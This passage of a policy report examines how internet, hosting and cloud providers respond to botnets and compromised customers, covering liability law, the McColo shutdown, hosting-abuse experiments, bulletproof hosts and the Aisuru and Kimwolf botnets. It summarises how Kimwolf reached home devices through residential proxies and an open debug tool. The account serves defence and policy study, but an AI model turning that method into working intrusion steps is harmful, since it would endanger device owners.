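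Liability protection is less clear for quarantine. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) includes "implementing protective actions" in its summary of what the Act shields from liability, but the immunity section lists only monitoring and sharing. Elsewhere the Act permits a company to operate defensive measures on its own systems to protect its own rights or property. This may well cover a provider that isolates a customer whose traffic is overloading its network, but it applies less clearly when the only victims are on other networks. The Act also excludes measures that substantially harm someone else's system without consent, and a customer might argue that losing the connection for a month is such harm.

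The Act was in force in early December 2026 under an extension that ends on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ran out at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years and the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, refuses to support a long renewal without new limits on government pressure over online speech.

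The lapses are a rough test of how much companies depend on this protection. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might be less willing to share information without it. Michael Daniel, head of an association of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. His members already had sharing arrangements before the lapses, so he is less likely to notice sharing that never started. Still, companies seem to have feared liability less than the warnings implied.

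Another federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services that act in good faith to block material they consider objectionable. In 2009 an appeals court applied it to the security company Kaspersky, whose software had blocked another company's programs. The law probably helps a provider that blocks traffic to a command server. It is less certain that it covers cutting off a customer altogether, because its wording refers to restricting access to material.

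### When an operator does nothing

US law mostly hasn't adopted the kind of liability Moore proposed for providers that ignore a notification. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the provider owed them a duty of care, and American courts rarely require one party to control another without a special relationship. The victim must also show that this provider's failure caused the damage. That is difficult when thousands of machines on hundreds of networks took part in the attack, and the victim's site would still have gone down if any one of them had been absent.

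Even a precise warning does not oblige a provider to act under the 2015 Act, which states that it creates no duty to warn or act on threat information a company receives. Subscribing to an abuse feed therefore creates no duty under the Act, though one could arise from another source.

Microsoft tried to establish a broader duty in the No-IP case by arguing that Vitalwerks was negligent because it didn't collect and publish its users' real names and contact details, check them against a "web reputation" service, or encrypt their passwords. EFF replied that the law required none of these measures, that publishing a database of users would be terrible practice, and that Microsoft's theory would make nearly every free network service negligent. The parties settled before any court ruled on the argument, so it is evidence only of what a plaintiff may claim.

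European law requires more of hosting companies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content or activity on its servers if it doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it must act quickly to keep that protection. A notice counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a diligent company to see the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A report that gives a command server's address, with logs of the orders it sent, might meet that standard, but a bare list of suspect addresses probably wouldn't. A host that loses the protection isn't automatically liable, because the victim still needs a claim under national law. Internet access providers have a separate exemption that doesn't depend on what they know, so a notice about an infected household doesn't remove their protection.

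The EU's NIS2 directive comes closer to a general duty of care. It requires telecoms, cloud and domain name companies to manage the risks to their networks and to limit the effect of incidents on their customers and on other services. Regulators can fine the largest companies up to EUR 10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the directive lets each company choose proportionate measures and doesn't require it to quarantine compromised machines. A provider would risk a fine if it ignored every report, but it could argue that emailing the affected customers was enough to comply.

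### Documented and feared liability

Neither dispute ended with a court ordering an operator to pay for how it handled a compromised machine. The verdict against Cox concerned music copyright and was overturned. The No-IP outage hurt many people, but Microsoft caused it under a court order and later settled. The studies of KPN's quarantine network mention no lawsuits. Some claims surely ended in unreported private settlements, so the true number of payouts may not be zero, but it is probably small given how many customers providers have suspended since 2008.

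The expense of a legal fight is better documented than the damages. Cox spent about eight years in court to establish that it owed nothing, and a small hosting company might not survive a case like that even if it won. That risk justifies some caution, but not the belief, which Van Eeten and Bauer encountered among company lawyers, that ambiguous law is a reason to leave infected customers alone. Clear contract terms, a working telephone line and a quick way out of quarantine cost little and address most of the risk of quarantining them.

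For American providers, the legal risk of not acting has meanwhile shrunk. The chance *q* of having to pay the penalty *D* was never high for malware, and the Cox ruling has probably pushed it closer to zero. Neither quarantining a compromised machine nor leaving it connected now carries a very large legal risk, so support costs and customers' annoyance are likely to decide what a provider does.

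## Hosting and cloud companies: McColo and the servers reported as abusive

A home internet provider that quarantines a customer removes one household from a botnet, while a hosting company can switch off the command server that directs all of the botnet's machines. But the customer renting that server usually pays more than a household does and may run a business on it. In November 2008, two networks disconnected the hosting company McColo, and the world's spam fell by about two-thirds.

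### Why two networks cut off McColo

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, California. Clayton (2009) reports in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that the company's customers included botnet controllers, fake pharmacies and sites with child abuse images, and that complaints about them had achieved little. McColo bought its connection to the rest of the internet from two larger "upstream" networks, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Either could stop carrying its traffic at any time.

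Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, spent four months gathering evidence from security companies and took it to Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing (Claburn, *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*, 2008). The newspaper contacted the two networks on a Monday, and Hurricane Electric dropped McColo within an hour, according to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*. McColo was offline by the end of Tuesday, 11 November. Global Crossing would say only that it cooperated with police, other networks and researchers to deal with malicious activity (*Junk e-mail drops after providers disconnect a California firm*, 2008).

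Security researchers had known about McColo for a long time. Datamation's *McColo and the Difficulty of Fighting Spam* credits the publicity with making the upstream networks act, and says many people asked why they had taken so long. The decision rule suggests an answer. McColo was a paying customer, and its spam harmed people who paid the upstream networks nothing. Coverage in a national newspaper raised *b*, the networks' own benefit from acting, by putting their reputations at risk.

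Krebs may also have given the networks evidence they lacked. A complaint about one address suggests that a hosting company has one bad customer, but his evidence covered the whole company. Hurricane Electric could have acted quickly because of that evidence or because of embarrassment, so the case doesn't prove that only embarrassment works.

### How far spam fell and how soon it returned

McColo's disconnection cut off the controllers of six major botnets from their machines. *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008) reports that the email security company IronPort measured a drop in spam of roughly 66 percent. Claburn reported another count, in which spam fell 60 percent, from 30.1 messages a second the month before to 11.9.

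Clayton checked these claims against seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply there too, while ordinary email stayed level. The provider had been rejecting up to 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who didn't exist, and that number fell to about 50,000. But blacklists caught a smaller share of the remaining spam, so a provider that relied on them alone would have noticed less improvement.

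McColo briefly got back online on Saturday, 15 November, when a reseller connected it to the European network Telia. Its botnets began spamming again, and Telia cancelled the connection within hours, according to Spamhaus, a non-profit that tracks spam and botnets. Clayton calls the drop in spam temporary and cites Google's figures, which showed volumes back near their old level by late March 2009, a little over four months after the shutdown. The compromised machines were still infected, so the controllers only had to find new servers and reconnect.

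Even so, two companies reduced spam worldwide for several months without quarantining any households. This worked because so many botnet controllers were at one host, and their operators had good reason to spread them out afterwards.

### Planted attacks at 22 hosting companies

McColo was an extreme case. To find out how ordinary hosts behave, Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon rented space from 22 of them, set up websites there and attacked those sites (*The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites*, 2013). Twelve of the hosts were among the world's most popular and ten were regional. All sold shared hosting, in which many customers' sites sit on one server and only the host can install monitoring software.

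The researchers opened five accounts at each host and simulated a different attack on each:

- stealing (invented) credit card numbers from a shop's database
- installing a web shell and using it to add malicious code to the home page
- uploading a fake Bank of America login page, which simulated victims then visited
- running a bot that tried to contact a command server every hour
- storing two well-known malicious files.

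Free tools could block or detect four of the five attacks, and a simple firewall rule would have stopped the bot. After the attacks had run for 25 days, the researchers posed as members of the public and began emailing complaints.

Many of the 22 hosts blocked some malicious activity automatically. Eighteen stopped the bot completely, but none of them told the customer that a disguised program had been trying to make outgoing connections every hour for weeks. Only one host warned a customer about any of the attacks, and it took 17 days and found only one of the two malicious files.

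Complaints worked better, though half the hosts never replied to a genuine complaint. Of the eleven that replied, seven did so by the next day, while the slowest took 16 days on average. Five hosts suspended at least one account, and four removed files. One of those four deleted the customer's entire website, including the clean pages. Another gave the customer a few hours to clean up or lose the account, then did nothing when the fake bank page stayed online.

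The experiment dates from around 2012 and involved cheap shared hosting, so its rates may not apply to today's large cloud companies. But *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how shared hosts respond to warnings about vulnerable sites, found the same pattern. Most hosts interviewed believed that trouble on a customer's site could not harm their own infrastructure. Partly for that reason, many did not watch closely for abuse or make customers clean up.

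### Suspending a customer who has done nothing

Canali and colleagues also sent hosts false complaints about clean websites. One message said a page offended the sender's religion, and another said the page looked like a phishing scam, a site that imitates a real one to steal passwords. They sent these complaints to only 19 hosts, because three others had already closed the researchers' accounts.

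One regional host suspended a clean account on the day it received the phishing complaint. Another deleted every page and put up an "under construction" notice. A third reset the password and disabled the home page and a harmless photograph, listing both as malicious files. Two more threatened suspension, one over the religious complaint. Only four hosts replied that they had checked the site and found it clean.

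So about one host in six took action against an innocent customer because of a stranger's email. These customers were researchers and lost nothing, but a competitor could use the same trick against a real shop. The hosts that ignored every message avoided this mistake but also left the genuine scams online. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate of *f*, the chance that a suspension is wrong, but it shows that *f* depends heavily on whether anyone checks the complaint.

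### Whether a notice speeds up clean-up

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore tested notices on sites that criminals had actually compromised, using reports that the public sent to the anti-malware group StopBadware in autumn 2011. They sent some of the owners and hosts a detailed notice, some a brief one and some nothing. Within a day, 32 percent of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13 percent of those with none. After 16 days, the figures were 62 and 45 percent. The brief notice worked about as well as sending nothing, which suggests that recipients needed the details to find the malware.

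*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* tested whether the sender of an abuse report affects clean-up. The researchers reported websites infected by the Asprox botnet under three identities: an unknown individual, a university and StopBadware. Detailed reports again increased clean-up, but reports from the better-known senders did no better than the individual's. The minority of hosts that opened the linked clean-up advice were much more likely to fix the site, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

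The largest study, *Remedying Web Hijacking*, is observational. It followed 760,935 hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Where Google could write directly to the person running the site, clean-up was over 50 percent more likely and infections were at least 62 percent shorter. But people who give Google their contact details probably look after their sites better, so the randomised results are a safer guide to the effect of the notice itself.

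More recent experiments also found that reports increase removals. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) looked up 32,302 email contacts for 12,043 addresses that hosted malicious PDF files. Hosts that received a report removed significantly more of the files than a control group did. But removal can be slow. The malware-tracking project abuse.ch (2018) measured 38,924 of its own reports and found that the reported content stayed up for an average of three days and two hours, by which time a phishing page may have done most of its damage.

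All these studies relied on outside observation of hosts. *Tickets to Hide* instead used the internal records of a host with a reputation for tolerating abuse, which Dutch police made available. Whether the host told its client about a report depended heavily on who had sent it and what it was about. Reports of child abuse images and spam led to action, unlike reports of copyright infringement. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment in which the sender's reputation made no difference, because that experiment compared three polite strangers, none of whom could do a host much harm, unlike police and blacklist operators.

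Some authorities now remove malware from servers themselves, without going through the hosting company. In June 2026, Dutch police removed malware from WordPress sites that criminals were using to infect visitors, as part of an operation that cleaned 14,971 sites. They then told the owners to change their passwords (Dutch police, *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish*). In November, US authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers. The malware had been linked to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*).

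### How a cloud company handles a hijacked account

A cloud company rents out computing power by the hour, and a customer's software can start new servers without anyone's approval. Someone who steals the customer's password or access key (a code that lets software control the account) can therefore start hundreds of new servers, often to mine cryptocurrency, and leave the customer with the bill.

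Large cloud companies deal with this in roughly the following order.

1. Detection. The company notices a sudden jump in usage, receives a complaint, or finds the customer's access key published online, usually because a programmer included it in shared code by accident.
2. Partial restriction. When Amazon finds a published key, it can automatically block that key from actions such as starting new servers, while the customer's existing servers keep running. This resembles a leaky walled garden.
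3. Warning and deadline. Amazon asks customers to answer an abuse report within 24 hours. Google's cloud terms also give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation, except in emergencies.
4. Suspension. The company can isolate one server or close the whole account.
5. Reinstatement. The customer changes all passwords and keys, deletes whatever the thief added and explains what happened. Some hosts in the experiment by Canali and colleagues also wanted a signed letter or a copy of an identity card.

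The choice in step 4 is difficult because isolating one server leaves the stolen key working, so the thief can start another. Closing the account stops the thief but also takes down all the customer's healthy servers. This is the same problem as in the No-IP seizure, but within a single account.

The dispute over the bill comes last. Contracts normally make customers responsible for anything done with their passwords, but cloud companies often waive some or all of the charges as a goodwill gesture if the customer secures the account. They decide case by case, so a victim can't count on a waiver.

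### Victims, paying criminals and stolen cards

A hosting or cloud company's interests depend greatly on who is paying for the misused server.

| Customer | What happens to the payment | What suspension does to the company | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked paying customer | Customer disputes the thief's usage | May lose a good account | Warning, then a limited suspension |
| Criminal who pays | Company keeps it | Loses the income but also the complaints | Depends on whether staff read complaints |
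| Criminal with a stolen card | Bank takes it back | Stops a loss | Immediate closure |

Suppose a customer who usually spends EUR 300 a month has an account hijacked, and the thief runs up a EUR 10,000 bill over a weekend. (These figures, like those below, are invented.) If the company waives the charge, it has given away the computing power. If it demands payment, it may lose the customer and never collect the money. Either way, it gains from stopping the thief quickly, but it wants to leave the customer's own servers alone. This incentive disappears when the intruder uses little computing power. A command server hidden on an existing machine, for example, adds almost nothing to the bill, and neither the company nor the customer may notice it.

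If a criminal pays EUR 50 a month for a server that attracts ten complaints a month, and each complaint takes EUR 20 of staff time, a host that reads them loses EUR 150 a month and should be glad to close the account. A host that deletes the complaints unread earns EUR 50, which gives it an advantage over careful hosts until a blacklist or an upstream network intervenes.

When a customer pays with a stolen card, the cardholder disputes the payment and the bank reverses it, usually adding a fee. The future profit *V* is then negative, so the company has a financial reason to act. Canali and colleagues observed behaviour consistent with this. A host that found malware gave its customer 24 hours to respond, but three other hosts that suspected fraud closed all the researchers' accounts within hours and told them to find another company. These closures were also mistakes, because the researchers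 had paid with their institute's money.

### Hosts that sell tolerance of abuse

Some hosting companies make a business of ignoring complaints. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies in six countries, defines a bulletproof host as one that "knowingly and intentionally markets and leases" infrastructure to cybercriminals. The Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, published a paper that distinguishes such companies from "bad hosting", meaning hosts that don't know about the crime on their servers and do very little to prevent it. Van Eeten and Bauer had heard about these careless hosts in 2007. Better notices might persuade careless hosts, but bulletproof hosts treat a notice as proof that their service works.

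Virtualine was unusually open about this. It told users of a hacking forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). It also sold an "additional protection plan". When the police sent an official request about a customer, Virtualine would move the customer's server to a shell company and switch it back on. Its rules banned child abuse material, yet it kept hosting a site that sold such images, even after warnings from authorities in three countries.

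US authorities seized Virtualine's main domain name in October 2026. The company had received almost a fifth of the criminal payments that the research firm TRM Labs traced to bulletproof hosts that year (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). A Russian drug market was the largest payer. TRM cautioned that losing a domain name makes a host harder to find but doesn't show that its servers have stopped. In July, a federal grand jury in Ohio had indicted three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses (Law360, *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*).

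Bulletproof hosts are hard to block by address. CISA and its partners warn that these hosts increasingly resell servers rented from legitimate companies, so their addresses are mixed in with those of innocent customers. A host with its own network can register a new network number in two to five business days and move its addresses there. The agencies therefore recommend blocking only addresses that providers are confident are malicious, logging each decision, and responding quickly to reports of mistakes. They also suggest that internet providers agree to block a bad network's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and repeat the block until the network removes the offenders. Action against bad networks would then be routine, rather than depending on a newspaper as it did with McColo.

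### What the counts of command servers show

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 14,952 command servers between January and June 2026, 30 percent fewer than in the previous six months. It ranks networks by new command servers, which point to weak checks on customers, and by the number still active, which indicates how well a company responds to reports.

| Network | New command servers | Active command servers |
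|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 1,017 | 77 |
| Stark Industries | 931 | Not in the top 20 |
| Alibaba | 588 | 71 |
| Virtualine | 382 | 16 |
| Amazon | 335 | 41 |
| Microsoft | 172 | 25 |

According to these figures, the large cloud companies attract many criminals and remove most of them. In the Spamhaus article *Botnet Spotlight*, Arnold (2026) publicly urged DigitalOcean and two other networks to do more. DigitalOcean then cut its active servers by 56 percent in six months. The timing suggests that publicity still helps, but active servers also fell at most of the networks in the ranking, including several that Arnold didn't name.

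However, the number of active servers is a poor test of good faith. Spamhaus describes Stark Industries as a bulletproof host, yet Stark had too few active servers to make the list, and Virtualine had fewer than Amazon. Their customers may change addresses so often that few addresses stay active for long, and Virtualine's practice of moving servers to shell companies would also lower its total. Amazon is also a far larger company, so its higher count is weak evidence about its standards.

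Arnold expected the pressure on large clouds to push controllers towards other hosts rather than reduce their number. The 30 percent fall is better than Arnold forecast, but the same report found more than twice as many .com domain names linked to command servers as before. Spamhaus acknowledges that abuse desks are "under enormous pressure" and can't easily act on every report.

### Two hundred servers and 17 million devices

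A Dutch case from 2026 shows how much one hosting provider can achieve. A security researcher told the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre about a botnet, and the centre brought in the police. According to the centre (NCSC, 2026), 200 servers in the Netherlands controlled at least 17 million infected devices, including computers, tablets and phones. The police seized several of the servers from a hosting provider for their investigation, and the provider then took the botnet offline. NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) identifies the botnet as Asocks.

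That works out at 85,000 devices per server. Quarantining the devices would have involved internet providers worldwide and cost about EUR 290 million, at the EUR 17 per quarantine estimated for KPN. The centre doesn't explain how it arrived at 17 million. The devices presumably stayed infected, as infected devices did after earlier takedowns. The provider acted only after the police arrived. Its account of when it first knew about the servers isn't public, so it's unclear whether it was careless or merely uninformed.

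### Identity checks for foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed making American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) traces the proposal to a 2021 executive order on foreign cyberattacks and a later one on AI. Under the part based on the AI order, companies would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

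A company would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer (Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*). Resellers would have to do the same, which matters because bulletproof hosts often rent through them. If a company couldn't verify someone, its procedures would have to include refusing the account, limiting it while checks continued, or closing it. Mondaq notes that the procedures would also need a remedy for legitimate customers who failed the check and for people whose identities criminals had used.

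The law firm Sidley warned of higher compliance costs and risks for American providers in its *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024). The objection to cost is reasonable, because foreign customers could choose a foreign company that asks fewer questions. But many hosts already bear some of this cost. In the study by Canali and colleagues, seven of the twelve global hosts asked for a copy of an identity document for at least one account, whereas only one of the ten regional hosts blocked a registration. Late checks can also disrupt customers. Two hosts asked for documents after the customer's website was live and took it down for several hours.

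A stronger objection is that the checks would work unevenly. They would make stolen cards harder to use, but companies already have good reason to prevent that. Criminals who pay for their servers could hire someone with genuine papers or claim to be American. The checks would do almost nothing about hijacked accounts, since the real owner has already passed, and a rogue AI agent could also use a hijacked account. The checks may help most afterwards, when investigators want to know who rented a server.

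AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the AI order, which removed much of the basis for the reporting requirement but left the 2021 order in place. No final rule appears to have followed by late 2026, so cloud companies still largely set their own policies on identity checks.

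## Aisuru and Kimwolf: infected homes that overloaded their own providers

A compromised home machine mostly harms strangers, so its provider has little reason to quarantine it. In autumn 2025 two botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, gave some providers more reason by sending so much attack traffic out of people's homes that it slowed the connections of neighbours with no infected devices. For these providers, the saving from quarantine, *b* in the decision rule, was well above zero. The botnets are therefore a good test of whether providers act once they bear part of the harm.

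### How Aisuru took over routers and cameras

Aisuru appeared in August 2024. Its developers built it from the code of Mirai, the malware in KPN's quarantine trial. Mirai's creators had leaked that code in 2016. Brian Krebs's news site, KrebsOnSecurity (2025), reported on 10 October that most of the infected devices were home routers, security cameras and video recorders with outdated software or factory settings. Aisuru's operators scanned the internet for such devices. They also reportedly broke into the server from which Totolink, a maker of cheap routers, distributed updates, and used it to spread malicious scripts. Some owners may have infected their routers by following the usual advice to install updates.

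Estimates of Aisuru's size vary. The October KrebsOnSecurity article gave 300,000 devices, and a second one on 28 October (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025) gave at least 700,000. In December, *Aisuru botnet* (2025), from the website-protection company Cloudflare, gave about 500,000.

Aisuru also gained from the earlier takedown of a rival botnet, Rapper Bot. In August 2025, US authorities charged an Oregon man with running Rapper Bot and seized its command servers, which left up to 95,000 compromised machines without a controller. Other criminals rushed to capture them, and Aisuru took more than a quarter, according to Jacobs in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*. Roland Dobbins is an engineer at Netscout, which sells protection against such attacks. He told KrebsOnSecurity that restarting and cleaning these devices helps only briefly, because something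 else generally infects them within minutes. The KPN researchers found much the same in their laboratory.

Still, a quarter of 95,000 is only about 24,000 machines, or 8 percent of even the lowest estimate of Aisuru's size. The takedown helped Aisuru, but most of its devices probably came from elsewhere.

### How Kimwolf got inside home networks

A home router normally blocks connections that start from outside, which protects badly secured devices behind it. Kimwolf, active since August 2025, got past the router through residential proxies. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* and a KrebsOnSecurity article of 2 January 2026 describe the method.

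1. Someone in the household has a device that runs proxy software. It may be a cheap Android TV box that arrived with the software installed, or a guest's phone with a free game that contains it.
2. The proxy service rents out the home's connection, and Kimwolf's operators send their own requests through it.
3. Proxy services usually refuse requests for the addresses that home networks use internally, such as 192.168.0.1. The operators set up domain names that pointed to those addresses, and the service let the requests through.
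4. The request reaches a TV box or digital photo frame whose maker left Android Debug Bridge switched on. This factory testing tool gives anyone on the same network control of the device without a password.
5. The operators use the tool to install their malware.

The TV boxes cost between $40 and $400, and people buy them through Amazon, Walmart and other large retailers, often to watch subscription channels for free. Synthient examined the exposed devices in the network of IPIDEA, a Chinese company that ran the largest proxy service, and found that 67 percent of the Android devices accepted commands without a password. Kimwolf infected vulnerable devices within minutes of their joining the network, and by the end of 2025 it controlled about two million devices, many of them in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia.

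After one attempt to take down its command servers, Kimwolf grew back from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days, according to Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage. The takedown had left the boxes online and as easy to infect as before. A strict walled garden would have kept attackers from reaching them, but only until the owners got their connections back with the same boxes still plugged in.

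Synthient warned eleven proxy providers on 17 December, and IPIDEA fixed the vulnerability on 28 December. This one company's software fix blocked Kimwolf's main route into homes without any internet provider having to contact a customer. But KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that by March several newer botnets were copying the method and competing for the same devices.

### How large the attacks became

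Both botnets launched distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites and networks with traffic. The table shows how the largest attacks grew, in terabits (trillions of bits) per second.

| Date | Peak size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, Mirai | 0.62 | KrebsOnSecurity |
| May 2025 | 6.35 | Cloudflare |
| Late September 2025 | More than 22 | KrebsOnSecurity |
| October 2025 | 29.7 | Cloudflare |

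By Cloudflare's conversion, the October peak equals the full bandwidth of about 139,000 typical American home connections.

Researchers disagree about which botnet launched it. Cloudflare attributes it to Aisuru, while Synthient attributes it to Kimwolf, which Synthient regards as Aisuru's Android version. KrebsOnSecurity had blamed Aisuru for the autumn's attacks, but wrote in January that Kimwolf was probably behind some of the activity and that different people seemed to run the two botnets.

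Many of the targets were companies that host servers for the game Minecraft. One of them, TCPShield, was hit with more than 15 terabits of traffic a second on 8 October. Its upstream provider, OVH, then told TCPShield it was no longer welcome as a customer, because the attacks had congested OVH's connections in Miami for weeks. OVH could disconnect TCPShield but not most of the infected homes, because they were other companies' customers.

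### When the harm reached the providers

Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the Australian provider that hosts TCPShield, studied the logs of that attack. Eleven of the twenty networks that sent the most traffic were American internet providers. AT&T's customers sent the most, and Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon were also on the list. Ferguson told KrebsOnSecurity that the outgoing traffic was starting to degrade service for those companies' other customers. Comcast replied that its network was not affected and could handle the traffic.

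In *ASERT Threat Summary*, Dobbins (2025) reported more serious damage. Several broadband companies had suffered "significant operational impact" from outbound attacks of more than 1.5 terabits a second. Some floods, of more than four billion packets a second, made line cards fail. Line cards hold a large router's network connections, so customers who had nothing to do with the attack lost service too. Dobbins doesn't name the companies, and Netscout sells equipment for filtering such traffic, but Ferguson's account is consistent with the report.

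A rough calculation shows how much this changes a provider's incentives. If 500,000 devices produced 29.7 terabits a second, each sent about 60 megabits a second, so an outbound flood of 1.5 terabits a second needs about 25,000 devices. Suppose one such flood costs the provider an invented EUR 1 million in repairs, calls and lost customers. Preventing it by quarantining all 25,000 devices would save EUR 40 per device, just above the EUR 39 that a quarantine cost in the earlier example. Quarantining would barely pay for itself if it prevented one flood, but easily would if it prevented several.

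But it is cheaper for the provider to filter the flood before it overloads the network. Dobbins describes two ways to do this with ordinary routers. The routers can drop or slow packets that match the attack's pattern, though they have room for only a limited number of filtering rules. They can also discard everything from an infected address, including legitimate traffic, which amounts to disconnecting the household without a notice page. Either method has to start almost instantly, because Aisuru's attacks typically stayed at full strength for only 30 to 70 seconds.

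Filtering traffic by pattern protects the provider and keeps the customer online, but it leaves the device infected, as DNSChanger's substitute servers did. The overload therefore gave providers a stronger reason to buy filters than to quarantine customers.

By late October 2025, Aisuru's operators were also renting its devices to proxy services, partly to serve companies that collect web pages for AI projects, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Kimwolf's operators offered unlimited proxy traffic for $1,400 a month. Proxy traffic doesn't suddenly flood the internet provider's whole network, so the provider has less reason to act.

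### What network operators told one another

In *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, posted on 16 January 2026, Corey Smith (2026) asked members of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list to help small providers like his stop traffic from infected customers. Fifteen people took part in the three-day discussion. They are not a representative sample of the industry, since they chose to write, and one of them, Mel Beckman, sent nearly a third of the messages. Only a few described infected customers of their own. The thread is still useful because participants gave their reasons and challenged one another's.

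The evidence mostly suggests that a provider can find its infected customers, although Beckman argued that it can't. He wrote that the devices don't scan for new victims, their attack packets look like web surfing, and encrypted look-ups hide their contact with command servers. William Herrin replied that a modern botnet does many things and the provider only has to catch it doing one. According to Dobbins, the attack packets carry the sender's real address, so a provider can trace them to a subscriber, and many have odd combinations of settings that ordinary browsing wouldn't produce.

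Jon Lewis, an engineer at the provider Blue Stream Fiber, had already found some of his infected customers by recording which ones tried to contact known command servers on a Spamhaus list he was testing. Beckman's argument is stronger for attacks that imitate web requests. Such attacks may become more common, since a newer version of Kimwolf disguises its attacks as Chrome browser traffic, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*.

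Beckman also wrote that customers break no rule by using all the bandwidth they pay for. That is true of a large download but not of an attack on a stranger's server, and he accepted that a provider may cut off customers whose traffic it can identify as abusive. His objection therefore holds only if the provider can't tell an attack from heavy use. His comparison of providers to common carriers doesn't change this, and it is wrong for American broadband.

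Benjamin Hatton, who works for a small provider, said that when customers call about slow internet and staff trace it to a streaming box moving terabytes of data a day, the customers answer, "but I bought it from Walmart/Amazon", or accuse the company of trying to sell them cable television. Hatton wanted mainstream press coverage that he could show them. Beckman suggested asking callers to switch the box off and see whether the connection improved. Tim Burke doubted that any article would help, because he had seen owners of these boxes advise each other online to turn off their provider's security features.

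Quarantine doesn't depend on winning this argument, because customers want their connection back. Many in the 2019 Dutch trial gave that as their reason for acting. But those customers were asked to fix or unplug devices such as cameras, and people may fight harder to keep free television. Hatton's account also shows that customers call even when the provider leaves them alone, so some of the support cost *s* that a provider blames on quarantine would arise without it.

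Lewis raised a more practical difficulty. He called cleaning up customers' equipment a "non-starter" that could easily become a full-time job. He had logged in to one customer's router and found the infected device's internal address, but he could trace its hardware number only to a Chinese company he had never heard of. He could have blocked the device and waited for the customer to notice what had stopped working. But he asked how the owner of a television box or thermostat would then remove the malware, and what would stop it from coming back.

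Herrin had customers turn devices off one by one until the bad traffic stopped, so staff never needed to know what the infected device was. Many of KPN's quarantined customers did something similar by disconnecting a device. This finds the infected device but doesn't repair it. Synthient advises owners of infected TV boxes to wipe or destroy them, but as with the XCPE boxes, wiping may not be enough. In that case, someone has to tell the customer to throw the box away, which Lewis plainly didn't want to do.

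Beckman first called commercial filtering a cost of doing business, but later described the "hefty fee" that such services charge. He added that a firewall able to block some attacks from inside the home would mean a $2,000 setup fee, which customers won't pay. Barry Greene recommended Shadowserver's daily reports of infected addresses instead. Cloudflare also gives internet providers a free list of addresses on their networks that have taken part in attacks. A small provider that can't afford filtering can therefore still find out cheaply which customers are infected. But it also has to pay staff to deal with those customers, and calls and emails were the largest cost in the KPN example.

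The participants also argued about blame. Mike Simpson wrote that providers hand out terrible routers and then shame the victims. Beckman answered that Aisuru ran on customers' own Android devices, which providers neither sell nor control. He was right about Kimwolf but mostly wrong about Aisuru, whose main devices, according to Dobbins, are home routers, cameras and video recorders. It isn't clear how many of those routers came from providers. Tom Beecher took a middle view, that providers should take reasonable precautions and users should know the basics. Whoever is at fault, only the provider can isolate the household's connection, so even if a negligent maker should be billed, its negligence is a poor reason to leave the device online.

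Suresh Ramasubramanian thought that combining outside feeds with walled gardens was about the only reasonable remedy. He asked what had happened to the walled gardens that Comcast and others had been working on, and nobody answered. The KPN trials support his case for walled gardens, but they also showed that a feed can miss many infections. Fast-changing addresses are another problem, as Cloudflare found that 74 percent of Aisuru's attacking addresses were active for two days or less. But in early October, the share of attack traffic from addresses Cloudflare had already seen rose from 43 to 87 percent within ten days. A daily feed would therefore miss many devices but still catch a good part of the traffic.

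Lewis's priorities give reason to doubt that outbound floods changed everything. He called stolen network capacity "probably the least of my concerns" and worried most about blacklisting, because large email companies were blocking his customers' addresses and the customers were calling him about it. Providers told Van Eeten and Bauer much the same in 2007.

### What providers did

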